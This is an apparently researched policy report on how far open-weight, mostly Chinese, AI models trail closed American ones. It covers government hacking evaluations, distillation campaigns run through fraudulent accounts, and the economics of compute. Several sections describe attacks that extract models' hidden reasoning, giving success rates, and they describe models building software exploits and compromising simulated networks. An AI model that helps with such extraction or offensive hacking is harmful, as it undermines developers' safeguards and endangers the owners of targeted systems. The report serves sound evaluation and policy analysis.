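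AISI also had models attack simulated company networks without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Completing the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking.

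AISI gives the network results less weight. It has only a few networks, and it can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. CAISI, using different tests, also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability four months behind, level with Opus 4.6.

In October, Jaeho Lee and Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as high on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. They used different tests from AISI, so their result doesn't show that the gap had grown since July.

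Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. Within a week, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at programming the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found it far behind the best closed models at hacking.

The institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asks it to build attacks. The best closed models built the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did so in none. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole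 attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could sometimes compromise a small, weakly defended network on its own if given initial access. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into months.

There is much less public evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

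### Why the same model gets different lags

Estimates of how far a single open-weight model trails closed ones can differ by a factor of four. The table compares six measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The figures for the Artificial Analysis index come from *How far behind is open-source AI*, a web page that tracks open-weight models against that index.

| Measurement | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
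|---|---|---|
| Developer's own comparison | About 2 months | 2 months or less, for coding |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | At least 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | No separate estimate | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

Developers often train models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, and may not remove all the test questions from their training data. Both can make a model's scores overstate its ability. This would explain why V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The mathematics test may also have been too easy to separate the two models, so training for benchmarks may not explain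 the whole difference. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results.

Private tests can also overstate the lag. To protect their questions, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose setups can have faults that lower the scores. Ihle and colleagues accept that this may have affected their data. CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself and checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. It still found overall lags of six to eight months, so faulty hosting probably explains little of the gap. Closed developers have also sometimes had access to supposedly private tests. Ihle and colleagues cite OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

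Getting a model to perform as well as it can, called elicitation, takes work. CAISI used a special prompt from GLM-5.2's developer for the mathematics tests, and the model's scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI did not try to tune the open-weight models to its tests, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker who has downloaded the weights could put much more effort into elicitation than a tester with dozens of models to assess.

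Models that companies keep private cause errors in the other direction. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, so counting from the release makes the lag nearly four months shorter than counting from the announcement. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public test results. Both warn that their figures may understate how far ahead the leading companies are. This matters a great deal for comparing national strength but less for an adaptation buffer, because defenders can't use a model that its developer keeps private.

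The hacking tests and private benchmarks are better guides for decisions about misuse than the public indexes, because the hacking tests measure the relevant skill and the private benchmarks are harder to train for. On that evidence, a lag of four to eight months is more realistic than two or three.

### Whether the gap is narrowing or widening

In May 2026, CAISI's chart of overall ability showed American models pulling away from Chinese ones, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out this difference and suggested that CAISI, a government body, probably had a political agenda. But CAISI's result doesn't need a political explanation, because Ihle and colleagues also found a growing gap on both public and private benchmarks.

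The trend also depends on the starting date. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months by June 2026, but Ihle and colleagues found that it had been growing since January 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later, in January 2025. V3 was level with a closed model almost ten months old, while R1 matched the early version of o1 after 4.3 months. Starting from V3's long lag therefore makes a falling trend likely, while starting from R1's shorter lag makes a rising one likely.

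The lag has also moved in different directions for different skills. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a company blog post, found that the average lag across 18 measures from Artificial Analysis had stayed just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while in most other areas it had risen moderately. On 3 December 2026, the date in the post's title, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. For hacking, AISI's estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

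Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, see a cycle in these ups and downs. A leading company makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic (using tools to carry out long tasks). Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, so they compared each era's models on benchmarks from that era. They found that with each new era, open models took half as long to match the era's first closed model.

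The pattern is based on only two comparisons, across three eras, so it could easily be a coincidence. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match a fixed target, the first closed model of each era. So the pattern supports Toner's view that a given capability soon becomes widely available, but it doesn't show that open models are getting closer to the newest closed ones.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November, is the latest argument that the gap is widening. It suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because Washington had restricted chip rentals in Asia and American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 points to 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index, whereas in July Fable 5 had led Kimi K3 by 60 to 57.

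But Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index between those dates. Raschka used another of the company's indexes, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. The nine-month figure was a forecast, while the best available measurement showed the gap shrinking. That doesn't refute the forecast, because Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro before the new restrictions had much effect.

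The evidence fits an overall lag that has risen and fallen since early 2025 without a clear trend, with open-weight models catching up faster in coding and hacking. A single release can change the lag within a day, so it would be unwise to base a law on the latest few months of data.

### What a lag in months cannot show

Regulators would most like to know how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed one, but nobody can measure that until it happens. Ihle and colleagues call this the forward-looking gap, and explain that their own figures are backward-looking because they count only gaps that open models have already closed. The figures therefore leave out abilities that no open model has matched, which may be the hardest to copy.

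AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, based on how long open models took to catch up with closed models released by February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether future open models will replicate those jumps.

Early results suggest that open models are matching some parts of those jumps faster than others, so a single lag figure for hacking would hide differences between skills. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the developer's own tests put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%). GLM-5.3 was well behind (54.4% to 78.0%) on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks.

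Lee and Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Defenders need to know whether attackers can download a model capable of such an attack, and they can't learn that from a lag in months.

Knowing the gap in months also doesn't settle how long a lead a government needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to comfortably slow its own AI development, and getting no clear answer. Qian concludes that the demand for a larger lead comes more from anxiety about losing a race than from any measured gap.

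The length of a lag also doesn't show its cause. Two developers could both be six months behind, one having done its own research and the other having trained on the leaders' outputs.

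## Whether followers depend on copying the leaders' outputs

If Chinese developers keep up mainly by distilling American models, American companies could make their best models scarce again by closing off access to them. If those developers would have caught up anyway, closing access would cost American companies sales and do little to protect their lead. There is good evidence that several Chinese companies have trained on American models' outputs on a large scale. It is much less clear how much further behind they would be without those outputs.

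### What distillation can transfer

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. As Toner told the Senate in April 2026, developers of language models now often use it to make training data. They prompt a strong model (the "teacher"), keep its answers and train another model (the "student") on them. American companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer faster, cheaper models.

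A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that copying is appealing because an American model answers a difficult question once, and a Chinese team can then keep the answer and train on it (NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). The number of copied answers can be small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

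*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) divides training into three stages. Pretraining teaches a model language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mid-training adds knowledge of a particular field, such as medicine or code. Post-training brings out specific behaviour, such as following instructions or working through a maths problem. Nathan Lambert writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that smaller developers use distillation mainly in post-training. They still need a strong base model from the earlier stages, and building one takes a great deal of text and compute. Toner therefore says that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of its work, but can't "steal" a model wholesale, as someone who took the weights could.

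Some skills may also transfer better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models at web programming, but on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks, it scored 32.2% while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That is plausible because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, so anyone distilling the public versions would struggle to collect many examples of serious attacks. Moonshot might also have put less effort into hacking than into web programming.

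### What reasoning traces add

A reasoning trace, the record of a reasoning model's intermediate steps, can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it valuable for training another model. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, warned that developers who let their models produce long traces were making distillation easier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now hide the full traces from users.

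OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment that measured how much more hacking skill a student model gained when trained on the teacher's exact traces. The baseline was training on what customers normally see: the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. Every training run began with the same pretrained student.

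Student models trained on exact traces generally did better on hacking benchmarks than those trained on summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. They kept this advantage after further training with reinforcement learning, when OpenAI let the models use more computing power for each answer.

All the students started out identical, so a better base model can't explain the difference. But the experiment compares two kinds of distillation, so it doesn't measure how much a student gains from ordinary answers compared with no distillation at all. That gain matters more for estimating how far Chinese developers depend on American models. OpenAI worries about ordinary answers too, because it thinks a student trained on many harmless coding tasks may learn skills that also work for attacks, and the student's developer may release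 it without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI also reported that the traces had become much harder to extract. In its own tests, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Someone making millions of attempts would still get some traces at those rates, though OpenAI would have many chances to notice. Outside attackers may also find approaches that OpenAI's automated ones missed.

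### The campaigns that American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, which leaves roughly three million for the other two combined. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to distil their models.

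Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba described a larger campaign. Quartz reports that the operators held nearly 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, and that Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment. The exchanges were spread over some 25,000 accounts, so each account averaged only about 27 a day. A busy programmer could easily match that, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot by looking at one account at a time.

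After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had also distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI later said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, but it did not say that they had succeeded.

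The NSA, CISA and the FBI made the broadest accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. By mid-2026, for example, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

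The agencies called distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", basing this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale and sophistication are good evidence of how much the companies wanted American outputs, but they don't measure how much those outputs improved the companies' models.

Some of the dates also limit what distillation can explain. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can only have helped with later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June export controls, the public had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Moonshot could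 have collected a lot of post-training data in that time, but pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months, so Fable 5 probably contributed little to Kimi K3's base model.

Academic researchers have found some independent evidence against Moonshot. For certain prompts, the output of its Kimi K3 model strikingly resembled the hidden reasoning of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. The researchers cautioned that the resemblance "cannot causally establish distillation". They found no similar resemblance between a DeepSeek model and Claude. That doesn't rule out distillation by DeepSeek, because a model trained only on Claude's visible answers, or on another company's model, might not pick up Claude's way of reasoning.

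### How Chinese officials and developers respond

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to NDTV, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. China has publicly rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

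An American official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, doesn't treat distillation as the only cause, but expects it to help China follow even faster. Toner also doubts that distillation is the main cause, and says the public information doesn't make clear how significant it is.

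American developers distil other companies' models too. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly". Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have probably distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. He objects to the use of false identities and breaking into hidden reasoning in some of the Chinese campaigns, and wants people to call that "abuse" rather than a "distillation attack".

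His account is also evidence that distillation, or training on a leader's answers, is not enough to reach the frontier, since few of those start-ups and research groups have done so. The Chinese companies that do come close must have something else, such as better base models, more chips or more skilled researchers, though distillation could still be necessary for them.

The best test would be a strong Chinese developer that doesn't distil, and ByteDance says it is one. It isn't among the six companies the agencies named. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that it would not rely on distillation even if it fell behind competitors for a while. On December 3 Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training ByteDance's large models, explained why in a speech published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 as *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). He expects distillation to become less valuable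 as models do more of their reasoning in forms that people can't read. He also said that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training quickly makes a model much better, but that the team then can't tell whether its pretraining was good and never develops a complete method of its own.

Zhu admitted that ByteDance is still fairly far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits the view that distillation helps a lot, and Zhang evidently thought that giving it up might set ByteDance back. But Zhu did not say how many months behind ByteDance is, and he also attributed the gap to the American companies' head start, larger resources and better data. We also have only ByteDance's word that it doesn't distil. One company's experience can't settle the question, though if ByteDance caught up, that would be strong evidence against the American official's view.

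### How the volumes compare with what training needs

Training uses so much text that millions of exchanges are a small amount by comparison. The table converts the figures into tokens, assuming that an average exchange or example contains between 1,000 and 10,000. This range is a guess, but the agencies' figures of "billions of tokens" from "millions" of requests also suggest an average in the thousands. The last two rows come from Zhu's speech, and the final row is an industry guess that he repeated.

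| Data | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong's 10,750 examples from o1 | 11–108 million |
| Claude exchanges alleged in February (16 million) | 16–160 billion |
| Claude exchanges alleged in June (28.8 million) | 29–288 billion |
| Distilled data that Zhu says would quickly improve a model | A few trillion |
| Pretraining data of a leading American developer | Nearly 200 trillion |

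Even at the top of the range, the Alibaba-linked campaign would have produced less than 0.2% of the text that leading developers are thought to use in pretraining. Copied answers on that scale can't replace pretraining data. They also fall well short of the few trillion tokens that Zhu mentioned, though a company could combine several campaigns, including undetected ones.

For post-training, the same campaign looks very large, with about 2,700 times as many exchanges as the Shanghai Jiao Tong dataset had examples. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value. When DeepSeek asked Claude to grade an answer, it may have received only a few words, but a reliable grade shows which of the student model's own attempts it should learn from. The count can also overstate the value, because developers discard weak answers and some exchanges from fraudulent accounts may not have been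 for training. Anthropic's September report, for example, found that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days.

Anthropic says the distillation campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. Doubleword found that open-weight models had closed most of their lag in coding, while falling further behind in most other areas. This is what we would expect if distillation mattered a great deal. But coding is also unusually easy to improve without a teacher, because a developer can run the model's code to check whether it works and reward the model accordingly. Chinese companies would also have concentrated on coding for commercial reasons.

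Distillation has therefore probably sped up the post-training of several leading Chinese models, and it may account for much of their progress in coding. The evidence doesn't show what share of the overall catch-up it explains, or that it was the main cause. Measuring that share would require training the same base model with and without American models' outputs and comparing the results. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the Chinese companies, also accepts that the gain from any one distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside.

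We can still estimate how much losing distillation would lengthen a follower's lag, using Amodei's guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. If distillation saves a follower a fifth of the compute it would otherwise need, losing it would add about two months, turning a six-month lag into eight months. If distillation saves half, losing it would add six months, turning the same lag into a year. Anthropic hopes for a US lead of 12 to 24 months, and ending distillation could not by itself extend a six-month lead to the top of that range unless distillation saves much more than half.

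### Whether companies can close off access

Brockman has argued that technology can solve the problem of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). OpenAI's November results are the best support for this so far, at least for hidden reasoning. OpenAI has also been taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

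RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues instead that technical measures alone, including ones that make distillation more expensive or its results worse, are unlikely to remove the incentives behind it, and that governments might need broader policy tools. Just Security similarly argues that a company that distils successfully gains a lot and faces almost no legal or commercial penalty.

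This is persuasive because a defence has to make distillation cost more than doing the same research independently, which is very expensive. A company that loses half of its accounts, or half of the benefit from each answer, may still find distillation cheaper.

Developers also can't hide a model's answers the way they hide its reasoning, because customers are paying for the answers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a contest between a teacher model that has to remain useful and a student model that adapts to the teacher's defences. The outputs that make the teacher more useful can also make it easier to imitate. To get around this for reasoning traces, Savani and colleagues propose adjusting how the model chooses each word so that the traces become poor training material while the model stays useful.

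The three agencies recommend subtly altering the responses that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security adds that a provider can move these users to a weaker model without telling them. If the provider suspects the wrong people, honest customers will get worse answers without knowing why. Toner warned the Senate that many defences are likely to flag legitimate users, and that some could make American companies less competitive.

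Some sources of training data would remain even if every American company secured its service. Tom's Hardware reports that third parties sell records of legitimate customers' conversations with American models. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. Chinese developers can also distil one another's open-weight models. None of these sources would give them the newest American model's full abilities on demand, but they would partly make up for the loss of direct access.

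Closing access would slow followers down but not stop them. Sytsma points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that a capability tends to get cheaper to reproduce once a leading developer has demonstrated it. Lambert relays investor Kevin Xu's argument that Chinese companies "addicted to distillation" will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. If so, cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but force its competitors to develop skills they now lack, which might help them in the long run. Kapoor makes a similar prediction, and Zhu's reasons for avoiding distillation suggest that at least one Chinese company already sees the risk of relying on it.

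The first results since companies tightened their defences don't show followers falling further behind. By mid-August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had blocked the attacks on hidden reasoning that the academic researchers had reported to them, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, lagged the leaders by less than Kimi K3 did. Moonshot may have trained it on data collected before the changes, however, and OpenAI's stronger protections arrived only with GPT-6.2 Astra. Chinese models that start post-training in 2027 will be a much better test.

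## What it costs to reach and run a given capability

Distillation is only one reason matching a model costs less than building it first. Cheaper chips and better training methods also lower the cost, even for a developer who doesn't copy anyone. But training is only part of the cost. Running a model also takes hardware, and some open-weight models are now so large that most people who download one can't run it.

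### Why followers can catch up with an old model but not the newest

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown report that the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute has grown quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

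This progress lets more developers afford to reach a given level of performance each year, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. It also lets each developer reach a higher level on the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year, and a leading developer has just trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. After two years, another developer could match that model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations (10²⁶ ÷ 3²). After about 2.1 years, matching it would take fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the new model would fall below the European threshold as well as the American ones.

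The leader benefits from the same better methods. If it again uses 10²⁶ operations after two years, it gets a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ with the old methods. If it has also increased its compute fivefold a year, as leading developers have done since 2020, its new model would have taken about 2.3 × 10²⁸ with the old methods. The follower has caught up with the leader's old model, but the leader's new one used about 225 times as much compute, after adjusting for better methods.

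The example assumes everyone gets the better methods at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that large developers may keep some of their improvements secret, which would slow followers down. They add that some dangerous tools may never need much compute. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

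A common estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but the true rate could be much higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of three- to fourfold, including Amodei's guess. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews more of the research and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the model in the example.

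| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute to match a 10²⁶ model after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (the example) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The rate also matters for the chip controls. An elevenfold advantage in compute gives a 21-month lead at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, but would give a lead of only about a year at tenfold.

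The estimates vary so much because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and models soon score near the maximum on the benchmarks used to compare them. Each estimate therefore relies on only a few models, and an unusual pair can distort it. For example, Epoch AI mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for a given performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

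The method of averaging also makes a big difference. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, measured how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each of several capability levels had fallen. A weighted average gave a sixtyfold fall per year, but the median was only sixteenfold.

Much of the improvement may come from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better methods cut it 3.7-fold. The data and methods were all public, so anyone can get these gains. Together the gains came to only 1.57-fold a year, but the experiment used at most 10¹⁹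 operations per model and left out synthetic data. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

Distillation adds to the access effect but not directly to the performance effect. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. So the cost of matching an existing model can fall faster than the cost of making the next advance. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest test score fell about 8,000-fold when they included small developers, but 50-fold among major developers alone.

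### Improvements that only large developers can use

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations but increases it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If most progress is like this, hobbyists will benefit little from it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to compare how much compute each needed. They compared the LSTM, a type of network that was standard before 2017, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the smaller changes developers have made to transformers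 since 2017 each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and by about the same amount at every size the researchers tested.

Extending these trends to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text produced 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as little as twentyfold.

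The large figure is much less certain than the small one. Epoch AI notes that an earlier version of the study extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, from tiny experiments to frontier models. Even if the figure is right, it is a bigger problem for hobbyists than for companies. A company that uses 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ is still training at a very large scale, so it would get most of the benefit.

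Past rates may also not continue because everyone already uses transformers, so nobody can catch up with a 2026 model by switching to them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues show that the same series of models can seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

But the compute requirement has kept falling since those two big changes. Mertens and colleagues found a fiftyfold fall among major developers for models released after both changes. Future progress might be slower than the highest estimates, but there is little sign that progress has stopped.

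### The argument that the leaders' advantage will shrink

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the stronger claim that small developers will approach the performance of the newest models too. It compares a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with a leader that starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. It argues that the leader's extra spending will eventually buy little extra performance.

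They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls as training compute *C* rises, according to a standard formula:

*L*(*C*) = *A* · *C*^(−α) + *L*₀

Here *L*₀ is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The paper uses *A* = 1070, α = 0.155 and *L*₀ = 1.7. With these values, ten times as much compute reduces the gap between the loss and *L*₀ by about 30%, however large the gap is.

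Both developers benefit as chips improve by a factor *g*ₕ = 1.4 a year and methods by *g*ₐ = 2.8. Only the leader benefits from the growth in its spending, *g*ᵢ = 3.57. If both start with compute *C*₀, the gap in loss after *t* years is:

Gap(*t*) = *A* · [(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)ᵗ*C*₀]^(−α) − *A* · [(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ)ᵗ*C*₀]^(−α)

The first term is the small developer's distance from the minimum, and the second is the leader's. Each year the leader closes about 34% of its remaining distance and the small developer about 19%, so the leader pulls ahead at first. Later, the leader is so near the minimum that it can gain little more, while the small developer is still improving. With these numbers, the gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks.

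The table shows the gap at several points. The last column changes one assumption, supposing that the small developer's methods improve only 1.35-fold a year, or about twentyfold over ten years.

| Years | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the small developer's | Gap in loss | Gap if small developers gain less from new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
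| 5 | 580 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 195 million | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The assumption that everyone shares new methods equally therefore matters. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also worked on the later study of LSTMs and transformers, and its results count against that assumption. The last column probably exaggerates the problem, because $1,000 bought about 10²⁰ operations even at the start, far more than the 10¹⁶ on which the twentyfold figure is based. The gap in that column still shrinks, but much more slowly.

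A small gap in loss can also mean a large difference in what models can do. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, the first completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and the second about 90%. Similarly, when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson extended their model to tasks with several steps, the leader's advantage lasted longer. They accept that small differences may also be decisive when models compete directly, as attackers and defenders do in hacking.

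The most doubtful assumption is that models only learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempt at a task succeeds. This can teach skills that are rare or absent in human writing, so the minimum loss on human text may no longer limit what a model can learn. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are uncertain whether their argument holds for models trained this way, which now include all the leading ones.

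Their evidence on training costs is inconclusive. They had no good figures for training compute, so they used the number of weights in each model as a rough substitute, and by that measure the gap seemed constant or growing. The argument is most convincing for tasks that a model can learn almost completely. For example, computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing more on that task.

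### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later said that turning V3's base model into R1 had cost another $294,000.

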